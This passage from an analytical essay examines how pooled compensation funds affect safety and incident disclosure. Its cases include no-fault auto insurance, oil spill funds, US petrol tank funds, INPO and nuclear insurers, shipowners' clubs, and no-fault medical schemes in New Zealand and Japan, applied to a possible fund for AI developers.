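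Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths. A 1982 study by Landes suggested that they had. Zador and Lund repeated the calculations in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite, while two other studies found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia think these studies mixed up two changes, because states that limited lawsuits made insurance compulsory at the same time. They separated the two by looking at states that had made insurance compulsory without limiting lawsuits. In those states too, deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell.

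Another study, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, covered all US states from 1982 to 1994 and also found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault. It allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault.

Canada's no-fault provinces restrict lawsuits to different degrees. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, compared four provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that hadn't, and estimated that no-fault increased fatal accidents by about 5 per cent overall. In Quebec and Manitoba, where crash victims can't sue over their injuries, however serious, the increase was 6.3 per cent. In Saskatchewan, which allows lawsuits over larger losses, it was 4.1 per cent. In Ontario, which allows lawsuits when an injury meets a written description of severity, Ghazal found no significant change in fatal accidents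 and a fall in accidents that caused injuries.

That is roughly the pattern to expect if the fear of being sued makes people drive more carefully. But seven provinces are a small sample, and they differ in weather, roads and policing as well as in insurance law. Based on the North American studies together, a modest increase in deaths is more likely than no increase, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

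The increase is also much smaller than in the invented example, where the equal split raised the poorer firm's accident rate by 41 per cent. Like the firm that destroys its own plant in an accident, drivers can be hurt in the crashes they cause, so they had a strong reason to be careful whatever the rules on lawsuits.

### Tanker spills

Large tanker spills have become much rarer since the first oil spill fund began work in 1978. Spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from roughly 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. They have not stopped, and the *Gulfstream*, the *Terranova* and the two *Volgoneft* tankers all had accidents in 2024.

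Crediting the funds with this improvement would be a mistake, because ships also changed a great deal over the same period. The United States began to require double hulls on new tankers in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, and an international rule soon followed. A double hull leaves a gap between the cargo and the sea, so a ship can hit a rock and tear its outer hull without losing any oil. After the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, governments removed single-hulled tankers from service sooner than they had planned. European port inspectors have also coordinated their checks since the early 1980s and can detain a ship they consider unsafe.

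The fall in spills doesn't prove that the funds are harmless either. A flat levy could have made oil companies less careful about the ships they hired while better hulls and inspections reduced spills. Without the levy, spills might have fallen faster. No one can blame the funds for the accidents of 2024 either, when sanctions had put many old tankers with doubtful insurance at sea.

Researchers could compare Michigan with its neighbours, which had similar tanks and kept their funds. No such comparison exists for oil tankers, because the same ship can unload in Rotterdam one month and in Houston the next, under much the same rules on hulls. The United States also has its own fund, although it stays out of the international ones.

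### Why flat prices and small retentions do the damage

Michigan's tank owners kept sharing their losses after 1995, because private insurance is also a pool, in which premiums from owners whose tanks don't leak pay for those whose tanks do. The typical deductible in 1997 was $5,000 or $10,000, so an owner with an average leak paid between 4 and 8 per cent of the cleanup cost. Owners became more careful even though insurers still paid for almost all of the damage. The big change was that a dangerous tank now cost more to insure than a safe one.

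Flat pricing therefore seems to have caused most of the damage in Michigan and its neighbours. The study is weaker evidence on retentions, since it didn't compare large ones with small ones. The case for a large retention comes mainly from the model. If a rich firm paid the first $500 million of any loss and a tenth of the rest, it would bear $550 million of the harm in the example, and its yearly chance of an accident would be 0.60 per cent, compared with 1.41 per cent under an equal split.

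A fund can also combine the two. Suppose the firm with $200 million loses all of it before the pool pays anything, and the fund can detect only half of any improvement in the firm's safety when it sets the contribution for the remaining $800 million. The firm would act as if an accident cost it $600 million. Its chance of an accident would fall from 1 per cent to 0.58 per cent, and victims would still receive full compensation.

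Moving to private insurers doesn't guarantee good pricing. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers charging too little to win customers, and even encouraging clients to hide information. The risk from petrol tanks was unusually easy to price because engineers understood rust, an inspector could see what a tank was made of, and thousands of leaks had shown which kinds failed.

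A fund for frontier AI developers would have none of these advantages at first. It could still set a large retention for a company with tens of billions of dollars, because that requires only an estimate of what the company can afford to lose. But for a start-up with $200 million and an equally dangerous model, most of the incentive to be careful would have to come from its contribution. The fund would have to set that contribution before anyone had seen the kind of accident it was meant to cover.

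## Whether a shared bill makes companies police one another

Firms in the same industry often know more about each other's safety than a fund's staff could learn from an inspection. They use similar equipment, hire each other's engineers and hear about near misses. If they have to pay for each other's accidents, they have a reason to inspect each other's sites, pass on advice and put pressure on a careless member. This might restore some of the care that is lost when firms share the cost of accidents.

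### What watching another firm is worth

Suppose a US reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of the $5 billion accident described earlier, in which the owners of all 95 reactors share $4.5 billion of the cost. A yearly $100,000 inspection that halved that chance would save the owners a combined $225,000 a year on average, more than twice its cost.

No owner would pay for the inspection on its own. The owner of one other reactor would bear only about 1 per cent of the damage, so the inspection would save that owner about $2,400 a year. A company with 20 reactors would save about $47,000. In a pool of ten firms, each member would save only $22,500.

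A joint body solves this problem. If the owners split the cost of inspecting every reactor, each pays $100,000 per reactor and saves $225,000. But an owner that stayed out would still benefit from inspections at the other plants, so the body needs a way to make every owner join.

### How INPO inspects reactors

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation, in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. They fund it through dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that every company operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had always been a member.

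INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant about every two years. Some of them work for other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team checks maintenance, engineering and radiation protection, and watches operators handle exercises in a simulator. It judges the plant against standards that often go beyond what the law requires.

At the end, INPO privately tells the company's chief executive the plant's rating, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a safety margin much smaller than it should be). By 2007, no plant had received a 5 in more than ten years.

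If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then its board. INPO can also suspend the company, but by 2007 it had never done so. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, retells a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO. After a utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

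### How insurance gives INPO more power

Suspension would be a severe penalty because a company could lose its insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to their own plants. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL provides essentially all such cover for US nuclear utilities. The NRC requires owners to have insurance for cleaning up a damaged reactor, so a company that NEIL rejected might struggle to keep its plant open.

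Trout reports in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, citing Gudgel (2023), that operators must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and that INPO's inspections affect NEIL's premiums. NEIL's staff can read the inspection reports at INPO's office. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* reports that NEIL also has a loss-prevention department, supported by nuclear engineers, and can charge members a retrospective premium.

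NEIL's policies don't pay members of the public harmed by an accident. That money comes first from American Nuclear Insurers, then from the premium that all reactor owners share. A bad INPO report can raise a company's cost of insuring its own plant, but it doesn't change what the company would owe towards victims of an accident elsewhere. A compensation fund that copied only the shared premium would therefore lack the financial penalty for poor ratings.

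### Whether INPO made reactors safer

INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s level.

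It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with, unlike in the study of Michigan's fuel tanks.

Some of INPO's narrower programmes provide better evidence. On visits in 2005, INPO found shortcomings in how owners of one type of reactor looked after the vessel that holds the core, and it wrote to the industry about them. On visits the next year, it found considerable improvement. A programme on generators had weaker results. Generator failures that cut power production or prolonged a shutdown had doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, but three years later it reported only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve.

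INPO's system has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor. INPO had been inspecting US plants for more than 20 years by then. It concluded that a weak safety culture had contributed, and it had managers at every US plant study the case.

Regulation may explain part of the improvement. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and it can revoke a licence if pressure from other companies doesn't work. Trout thinks the constant threat of more regulation helps keep INPO effective.

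Changes in electricity markets may also explain some of the improvement. From the late 1990s, many owners began selling power at market prices, so a plant that shut down unexpectedly earned nothing. That gave them a good reason to avoid shutdowns, with or without pressure from INPO. This explains the rise in output better than the fall in worker accidents, but INPO's figures compare only the early 1980s with 2007, so they can't show how much of the improvement came before the markets changed.

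Owners also feared that one company's accident would harm all of them. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima. If regulators closed a 1,000-megawatt US reactor for a year, its owner would lose about $320 million in sales, assuming the reactor normally ran at 91 per cent of capacity and its power sold for $40 per megawatt-hour. That is nearly twice the most the owner could owe in shared premiums after an accident elsewhere. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Place still gives this reason for its work, saying that a significant event at any plant, including a newcomer's, makes things difficult for the whole industry.

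### How much the shared premium mattered

The timing suggests that the shared premium had little to do with INPO's creation. As Trout points out, Congress made operators share the cost of accidents in 1975, but the operators didn't create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the premium was small then. But INPO was nine years old when Congress made the premium much larger.

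INPO's cost is also hard to justify by the shared premium alone. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or about $800,000 for each of the 104 reactors then operating. If reactor cores are damaged as often as the NRC draft report estimates, and one such accident in ten would use up the whole second layer, the shared premium costs an average of about $83,000 per reactor a year. To pay for itself through lower shared premiums, INPO would have to keep the risk of an accident below a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

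INPO can pay for itself much more easily by helping plants run well. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the rise in output from 63 to 91 per cent of capacity is worth about $98 million a year to the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. INPO's dues were worth paying if it caused even 1 per cent of that rise.

INPO is good evidence that companies can inspect each other thoroughly for decades. It is poor evidence that sharing the cost of compensation will make them do it, because the operators had stronger reasons to inspect each other and created INPO only after an accident frightened them.

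### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners' mutual insurers, known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, are a closer comparison because they cover harm to others, including oil spills, injuries to crew and damage to harbours. The 12 clubs in the International Group insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going ships by tonnage, and they usually insure the shipowner's layer of oil spill compensation.

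Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself. All 12 clubs share the next part, up to $100 million, and outside reinsurers cover most of the rest. Suppose a tanker causes $50 million of damage and its club is responsible for a tenth of shared claims. The club pays its $10 million plus a tenth of the other $40 million, which comes to $14 million, or 28 per cent of the claim. That gives it a much stronger reason to check its members' ships than a reactor owner has to check someone else's plant. The club's other members also have a reason to support the checks, because they may have to pay extra if the club's claims exceed its income.

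Clubs commonly inspect older ships before insuring them and can insist on repairs. A ship can lose its cover if it loses the approval of its classification society. A club can also decline to renew an owner's insurance, charge a careless owner more, or refuse to pay for losses that an owner caused deliberately or by trading recklessly.

The oil treaties prevent clubs from using most of these grounds against spill victims. A club that has certified a tanker's insurance must pay victims up to the legal limit unless the shipowner caused the pollution through wilful misconduct. It may then be able to recover the money from the owner, and so penalize a breach of its rules without leaving victims unpaid.

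A ship that the clubs reject may keep sailing. Its owner can buy cover from a weaker insurer, register the ship in a less demanding country, or rely on doubtful documents. The clubs' members may become safer while the worst ships go elsewhere, some of them into the shadow fleet. If one of these ships spills oil, oil receivers may have to pay the owner's share too, as with the uninsured *Gulfstream*. A US nuclear operator can't keep operating this way, because it can't legally run a large reactor without the required liability insurance.

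### Secrecy and collusion

INPO's members agree not to distribute its inspection reports outside their companies. They also try to keep INPO and its documents out of lawsuits. Engineers may speak more frankly to inspectors if a claimant's lawyer is unlikely to read what they said. But this confidentiality also keeps people who live near a badly rated plant from learning its rating.

INPO encourages companies to show their results to the NRC, and lets NRC staff observe some of its work if members agree. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure someone reports it. But the utility that lost its executives had ignored private warnings, and INPO got results only after it took those warnings to the NRC.

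Other members may also want to keep bad news from the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor. The two settled abruptly after the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both of them, which cut short a public examination of the accident. Other plant owners, who inspected each other out of concern for the industry's reputation, had pressed them to settle because they feared more bad publicity, according to Trout.

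A body that controls access to insurance could also keep out competitors. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of the nuclear industry, argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't want new competition. He adds that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Place says INPO wants to help newcomers build and run their plants safely. Strict standards could serve either purpose, and outsiders can't easily tell which when the ratings are secret.

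Trout also warns that where victims must prove carelessness, an insurer that covers a whole industry might oppose a new safeguard that would prevent accidents. Courts often judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry. The insurer would want every firm to meet the existing standard, but it could lose money if the standard rose, because more of its clients would then look careless. Strict liability reduces this problem because the insurer has to pay for the harm whatever the usual practice is.

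### When insurers reduce accidents

Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer when firms would otherwise take too little care and the insurer does enough to correct this. Firms may take too little care because they are judgment-proof, but he also lists other reasons. Safety research is less profitable when competitors can copy it. Founders may be overconfident or expect the government to rescue them. A start-up may also worry more about running out of money next year than about a rare disaster.

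In his view, insurers work hardest when they cover large risks for a few big clients, because they can't safely wait to learn from claims which clients are dangerous. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals do best, since their policyholders gain from fewer accidents and can put pressure on each other. An insurer without competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can use the results to win its clients. Clear, strict liability helps by leaving less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

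Trout expects national compensation funds financed by a flat levy, such as the US oil spill fund, to weaken prevention most and do nothing to make firms safer, so he considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. On this view, sharing the bill makes an industry police itself only if someone can also inspect firms and penalise the careless ones.

Sceptics reply that insurers often find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about clients' security. Another study found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Sceptics can also point out that Three Mile Island melted down while a specialist, American Nuclear Insurers, was providing its liability insurance.

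Trout accepts that this last objection has some merit, but takes it as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by investors. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one accident, since INPO's inspections and tougher regulation began at about the same time. His general case for mutuals is better supported, because even leading sceptics accept that mutuals can reduce losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that an insurer could tell which AI companies' technology is more dangerous. Trout replies that the insurer could still charge more to companies with larger operations and refuse cover to those that lacked a particular safeguard, much as cyber insurers already require clients to use a second login check. He admits that charging by size would give companies a reason to do less of a risky activity but might not make them more careful. Requiring safeguards could make them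 more careful, but only if the insurer knew which safeguards worked.

The mutual of AI developers that Trout favours could borrow engineers from its members to help with this, as INPO does. INPO reports that nuclear companies continued to share safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors, although they kept their costs and sales plans private. AI developers might find it harder to separate safety information from commercial secrets, because a log showing how an agent escaped from a test could also help a competitor work out how the agent was built.

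## Whether pooling makes incidents easier to admit

INPO's inspectors visit a nuclear plant only about every two years, so even a well-run pool depends on its members to admit accidents that nobody else has noticed. Sharing the damages reduces what a member pays after admitting an accident, but the member still faces the other consequences, which may be worse.

### What an admission costs

A company that admits an accident may have to pay a fine on top of the damages it owes. It may also lose its licence, or lose customers to a competitor that looks safer. Its managers may lose their jobs or, like the men convicted over the *Agia Zoni II*, face prison.

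Industries differ in how much damages matter compared with the other consequences of admitting an incident. The owner of a leaking petrol tank mostly worries about the cost of the clean-up, which a fund can cover almost completely. A company that sells software to banks might worry far more about its reputation with them than about damages. Even a fund that paid every victim in full would leave that company's main reason to stay quiet in place.

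Governments also have other reasons to stay silent. Admitting an accident in a military programme reveals to rivals that the programme exists and roughly what it can do, and any serious accident can embarrass a government at home and abroad. A government may care little about damages, because foreign victims find it very difficult to make a state pay.

### When it pays to disclose

A simple condition shows how these costs interact. Suppose an accident does harm *L*, and the operator pays a share *a* of it. *C* is everything else that the operator loses once the accident is known, such as fines for the accident itself and lost customers. If the operator hides the accident, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, and it then pays an extra penalty *P* for the concealment. An operator that cares only about its average loss will disclose if

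*aL + C < q(aL + C + P)*

The left side is the cost of disclosing, and the right side is the expected cost of hiding.

Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm, for which the operator must pay, and would cost the operator another $50 million in other ways if it became known. If the operator hides the accident, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be discovered and the operator will also pay a $100 million penalty. Without a pool, disclosing costs $150 million and hiding costs $125 million on average, so the operator hides the accident. If a pool cuts the operator's share of the damages to a tenth, even for a hidden accident that is later discovered, disclosing costs $60 million and hiding costs $80 million on average, so the operator discloses it.

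This result holds only if *C* is fairly small. If the operator stood to lose $150 million in customers and fines, it would hide the accident even with the pool.

| Arrangement | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, other costs of $50 million | $150 million | $125 million | Hides |
| Pool pays 90 per cent, other costs of $50 million | $60 million | $80 million | Discloses |
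| Pool pays 90 per cent, other costs of $150 million | $160 million | $130 million | Hides |
| The same, but the fund recovers its $90 million from an operator caught hiding | $160 million | $175 million | Discloses |

The chance of discovery matters at least as much as the pool. With other costs of $50 million, an operator without a pool will disclose if the chance is above 60 per cent, and one in the pool will disclose if it is above 37.5 per cent. The pool therefore changes the decision only when the chance lies between those two figures. It makes no difference for accidents that everyone can see or that almost nobody could detect.

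Pooling can also make an operator less willing to disclose, because hidden accidents often get worse and other members pay for nine-tenths of the extra damage. A leak spreads, or malicious software copies itself to more machines. Suppose the harm triples to $300 million before anyone discovers it, and the operator's other costs are again $150 million. Without a pool, disclosing early costs $250 million and hiding costs $275 million on average, so the operator discloses. In the pool, disclosing costs $160 million and hiding costs only $140 million on average, so the operator has a financial reason to hide the accident.

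### Recovering money from operators that hide accidents

A fund can correct this by sharing the cost only for members that report promptly. In the last row of the table, the fund pays the victims and then recovers its $90 million from an operator that hid the accident. This adds half of the $90 million to the expected cost of hiding, raising it from $130 million to $175 million, so the operator discloses. The rule also works when the harm triples, since an operator caught hiding would then owe the full $300 million. Unlike the recourse described earlier, this rule gives the operator no reason to hide evidence of carelessness, because the fund's claim depends only on when the operator knew about the accident and when it reported it.

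The fund must still pay the victims first, because they didn't hide the accident. Refusing to pay them would also make discovery less likely, because people who expect compensation have a good reason to report that they were harmed. If concealment cancelled their claims, victims who uncovered it would lose their compensation.

Private insurance contracts often require the customer to report a loss quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that AI insurers should encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company that wants its claim paid could then have a reason to provide useful information. But when the claim is for harm to somebody else, a developer that delayed the report could leave the victims waiting for compensation.

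Recovery fails if the operator has too few assets to pay what it owes. An operator with $100 million in assets would lose $60 million by disclosing the accident in the second row. If it hides the accident, it has a 50 per cent chance of being found out and can lose no more than its $100 million, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. No penalty, however large, would change its decision. Raising the chance of discovery to 70 per cent would, because it could then expect to lose $70 million by hiding the accident.

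### Funds that pay the party that reports

Some funds do more than reduce a debt. They bring money to whoever reports the accident, which is a much stronger reason to speak.

When a tanker spills oil off the coast of a member state, the government can claim its reasonable clean-up costs from the 1992 Fund. The government caused none of the damage and owes nobody compensation, so it gains by reporting the spill as soon as it can. Fishermen and hotels gain for the same reason. The shipowner doesn't gain from reporting, because the compensation goes to others and its liability is normally capped whether or not it reports the spill first.

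A petrol station owner is unusual in being both responsible for the leak and the fund's main beneficiary. If he reports the leak, the fund pays most of the cost of cleaning his land, which he can then sell or borrow against. The operator in the third row of the table, which hid the accident even in a pool, would disclose it if the fund also gave it a benefit worth more than $30 million and withheld that benefit from operators caught hiding accidents.

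Most developers of AI systems would be more like the shipowner, because the money would usually go to strangers their agents had harmed. The tank funds are therefore the most favorable test of whether pooling encourages disclosure, and a good result there might not carry over to an industry whose accidents happen on other people's property.

### Reporting deadlines in US tank funds

The general federal rule already requires tank owners to report a suspected leak to the state or local regulator within 24 hours, or another reasonable period that the regulator sets, as EPA's *How Do I Report A Release From An UST System?* explains. Many state funds add their own penalty by refusing to pay, or paying less, when an owner reports late or not at all.

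| State | What the owner must do | What the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Report the claim within 60 days of discovering the leak | All cover |
| Tennessee | Apply within 60 days of a leak, or within 90 days of finding evidence of a suspected one | All cover |
| Minnesota | Notify the pollution agency | Up to the whole payment |
| Maine | Report the leak | An extra $10,000 at many kinds of site |
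| Texas, under its 1995 law | Assess the site, agree a clean-up plan and meet its goals, each by a set date | Up to $70,000, as the deductible rises from $10,000 to as much as $80,000 |

Pennsylvania's fund, the Underground Storage Tank Indemnification Fund (USTIF), lists the 60-day limit among its conditions in USTIF's *Claims Process*, and USTIF's *Underground Storage Tank Indemnification Program* warns that it will deny coverage to anyone who misses it. New Mexico has a looser version. It pays only for leaks that someone has reported to the regulator and the regulator has confirmed, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *How is the Corrective Action Fund financed?*

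Tennessee recently stopped setting higher deductibles for tank owners who broke its rules, though it kept another kind of penalty. For leaks from June 2021, the normal deductible was $5,000, but the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation (TDEC)'s *Petroleum Underground Storage Tank Fund* set it at $30,000 for owners who failed to report a leak and $10,000 or $20,000 for those who broke various equipment and monitoring rules. TDEC's *Notice of Rulemaking Hearing* (2025) proposed a maximum of $5,000 for everyone, and the change took effect on 9 April 2026. Tennessee Tank Talk's *Tank Fee Suspension Extension and Lowering Fund Deductibles* told owners that their compliance record would no longer affect the deductible.

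Owners still lose all cover if they don't apply within 90 days of the first evidence of a leak, even if tests haven't yet confirmed it. TDEC's *Fund Eligibility and Reimbursement* therefore advises them to apply as soon as they suspect one. For leaks that qualify, the fund now also pays for required site checks at its standard rates, with no deductible, which makes it cheaper to look for a leak as well as to report one.

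The deadline gives owners a much stronger reason to report leaks than the old deductible did. If a leak costs $125,000 to clean up, the average used in the Michigan study, an owner who applies in time pays at most $5,000, while one who misses the deadline pays the full amount if someone finds the leak. Ignoring fines and other costs, hiding the leak saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below 4 per cent. If the owner kept his cover after discovery and paid only a $30,000 deductible, hiding would save money at any chance below about 17 per cent.

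But once an owner has missed a strict deadline, he has a reason to stay silent. Reporting the leak now costs him $125,000 for certain, while silence might cost him nothing. He also gains from silence under the $30,000 rule, but much less, so the fear of a fine is more likely to make him report. In one Pennsylvania case, a company found contaminated soil while replacing three tanks in November 2007 and called the fund the following April. The fund rejected the claim because more than 60 days had passed. Another owner in the same position might not have called at all.

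Minnesota's law gives its board more room to judge such cases. The fund normally repays 90 per cent of an owner's costs, but the board can cut some or all of this if the owner didn't notify the agency. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Petroleum Tank Release Cleanup* requires the board to consider whether the failure was negligent, knowing or wilful, and how far a cut would deter other owners. The board could therefore let a confused owner who reported a month late keep most of his reimbursement, while denying any to an owner who filled in the hole and said nothing. Because the board has this discretion, owners can't be sure in advance how much a late report will cost them.

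The same law also makes leaks harder to hide. A contractor who helps remove a tank must immediately tell the agency if tests show contamination above state limits, so an owner who wants to conceal a leak needs the contractor to break the law too. This raises the chance of discovery even for owners who have no money to lose.

State funds differ in how well they protect victims when an owner reports a leak late. Maine comes close to the arrangement in the last row of the earlier table, though with a far smaller penalty. For an owner who hides a leak, the Maine Legislature's *Fund coverage requirements* adds the $10,000 to a standard deductible that runs from $2,500 for an owner with one underground site to $62,500 for an owner with more than 30. Above the deductible, the fund still pays eligible clean-up costs and third-party claims, including those from neighbours, up to $1 million for an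 underground site.

In Minnesota, the fund normally covers a neighbour's damages by reimbursing the owner who owes them. If the board reduces that reimbursement to zero and the owner can't pay, the neighbour may get nothing. The law gives more protection to someone who wasn't responsible for a leak but cleaned it up at the state's request. That person can recover all of their costs up to $1 million, and the state can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

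Maine also offers relief from penalties, which a compensation fund usually can't. Under the Maine Legislature's *Enforcement; penalties*, a person responsible for a spill pays no fines or civil penalties if he reports it within two hours, removes it promptly, and repays any money that the state's fund has spent on it within 30 days of a demand. This lowers *C*, the part of the cost that pooling doesn't change, but he still has to pay for the clean-up.

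These rules show what lawmakers think will make owners report leaks, but not whether it works. There seems to be no study that compares reporting before and after a state introduced such a deadline. A count of reported leaks alone wouldn't show whether the deadline worked, because it would also rise if more tanks leaked.

### Florida's amnesty

In 1986 Florida created the Early Detection Incentive programme, which promised to pay the whole cost of cleaning up any leak that a tank owner reported. Owners who reported suspected contamination between 1 July 1986 and 31 December 1988 would not be liable for the cost, according to *Prevention and cleanup of petroleum contamination of ground water*. The programme also protected them from state enforcement action, which the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Early Detection Incentive Program* calls a critical part of the programme.

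The state expected fewer than 1,000 reports and received 9,470, or more than 300 a month, according to EPA's *State Funds In Transition* (1997). In terms of the condition above, the programme reduced the owner's share of the damage to nothing and removed fines from his other costs, but only until the deadline. It also left him with a clean site. These terms very likely prompted some of the reports.

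The comparison with the forecast exaggerates the effect, though, because the forecast greatly underestimated the number of leaks. Florida DEP (2012) gives a different figure for the forecast, reporting that the analysis accompanying the 1986 law predicted up to 2,000 contaminated sites. By December 2011 the state knew of more than 25,000. Some of the 9,470 reports would therefore have come in without the amnesty, as owners replaced old tanks or buyers tested the soil, but there is no similar state without an amnesty to show how many. Florida also offered the money and the promise not to prosecute at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

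The openness was expensive for Florida, whose clean-up programmes left it with liabilities of well over a billion dollars. EPA attributes these to the number of leaks, strict clean-up standards, high groundwater and policies that favoured consultants. In 1992 the legislature began to phase out state cover for new leaks.

Because the oil from old leaks is already in the ground, an amnesty for them weakens prevention only if owners expect another amnesty for the next leak. Florida made that expectation reasonable by extending its programme several times and later creating others for abandoned tanks and for sites that had missed out. Wisconsin separated old leaks from new ones more clearly. Its fund paid for old contamination, but once owners had upgraded their tanks, they had to find their own cover for new leaks, usually from a private insurer. This gave owners a reason to report old leaks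 and look after their upgraded tanks.

Deadlines can also encourage owners to look for leaks they don't yet know about. Texas refused to cover leaks reported after December 1998, and EPA points out that owners usually find leaks while closing or upgrading their tanks, so owners had reason to start that work early. Michigan gave much shorter notice, declaring its fund insolvent in April 1995 and requiring all claims by 29 June. If many owners rushed to report old leaks that spring, fewer were left to find later, and some of the fall found in the fuel-tank leak study may have come from the deadline rather than from private insurance.

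### Treatment injuries in New Zealand

Medicine is a closer comparison for incidents that only insiders understand. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries through a public scheme and, in return, barred most lawsuits for damages over them. Until 2005, a patient injured by treatment had to fit one of two categories. "Medical mishap" covered rare and severe consequences of proper treatment. "Medical error" covered everything else and required a finding that a health worker had failed to take reasonable care.

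Doctors had little reason to fear damages, but a claim for medical error still meant alleging that somebody was at fault. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the scheme, had to investigate fault and report its findings of error to the bodies that discipline health workers. Doctors who helped patients to claim could be starting cases against themselves or their colleagues.

On 1 July 2005 New Zealand replaced both categories with "treatment injury". A patient must now show that treatment caused the injury, and that the injury wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. The claim doesn't require a finding of fault. ACC still reports to the authorities when it sees a risk of harm to the public, but it no longer reports a doctor just because a patient's claim succeeds.

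The change is useful evidence because lawsuits for damages had already been barred for three decades. Doctors still paid almost nothing towards damages, but the other risks of admitting an incident were reduced. Patients made more claims afterwards, and ACC accepted a larger share of them. Health workers normally help to file these claims, so the rise means that more of them put in writing that treatment had hurt someone.

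Claims would have risen even if every doctor had behaved as before, because the new definition covers many injuries that the old one excluded, such as complications that were fairly common or not very severe. The rise therefore doesn't prove that doctors became more candid. Nobody knows how many injured patients never learned that treatment was the cause. Hospitals also changed how they reported serious events in the same decade, and patients could complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate a doctor regardless of what ACC decides.

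### Birth injuries in Japan

Japan has run a narrower scheme since January 2009. It pays the families of children with severe cerebral palsy connected to their birth, without asking whether anyone was careless. A family receives ¥6 million at the start and ¥1.2 million a year for 20 years, or ¥30 million in total. Hospitals and clinics pay a flat premium for each birth, and almost all of them take part.

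Before the scheme, a family that wanted money or an explanation often had to sue. Doctors also feared prosecution, especially after police arrested an obstetrician in Fukushima prefecture in 2006 over a patient's death. A court acquitted him two years later.

The scheme pays the family and investigates the birth separately. A panel of specialists examines the records of each qualifying case, then sends the family and the hospital a report on the probable cause and the quality of care. It also publishes summaries without names, and another committee looks for patterns across cases. No routine national review of this kind existed before. The hospital must supply its records, so the family gets an account of what happened without having to prove carelessness first.

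Families can still sue, although they can't collect the same money twice. Lawsuits over obstetric care have become less common, but they had started to fall before 2009, and so had medical lawsuits generally. The acquittal in the Fukushima case may also have made doctors less defensive. It is hard to say how much of the decline the scheme caused, because there is no group of hospitals outside it to compare.

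Even a clear fall in lawsuits would reveal little about concealment. A hospital can hide why a child has severe cerebral palsy, but not the fact that the child has it. Japan's scheme is therefore good evidence that a no-fault fund can obtain explanations for injuries that are already known, but much weaker evidence that a fund would persuade a company to report an accident nobody has noticed.

### Warnings between states

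Neither the oil funds nor the US nuclear scheme makes victims' payments depend on how quickly the party at fault reported the incident. The oil funds' deadlines apply to people claiming compensation, and the reports they require from governments cover oil deliveries rather than spills. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator's premium doesn't depend on how quickly it notifies the regulator. Regulators enforce separate safety rules that require prompt notice.

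The oil funds give a coastal state a reason to act early because they pay for preventive work. But the state that warns others is usually the one expecting damage. A large spill is also visible from the air, so there has been little opportunity to test whether the funds would encourage anyone to disclose an incident they could have hidden.

A country may hide a nuclear accident for reasons other than liability. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation that morning. The Soviet Union never compensated other countries for the damage, so fear of damages probably explains very little of the delay. A fund that promised to pay Swedish farmers would not have addressed Soviet concerns about secrecy and prestige.

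Governments responded later that year with a treaty that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could cause harm across borders. The treaty neither pays states for giving notice nor fines them for failing to give it. A fund could in theory recover its payments from a government that had hidden an accident, as in the last row of the earlier table, but only if that government had agreed to this in advance and then paid.

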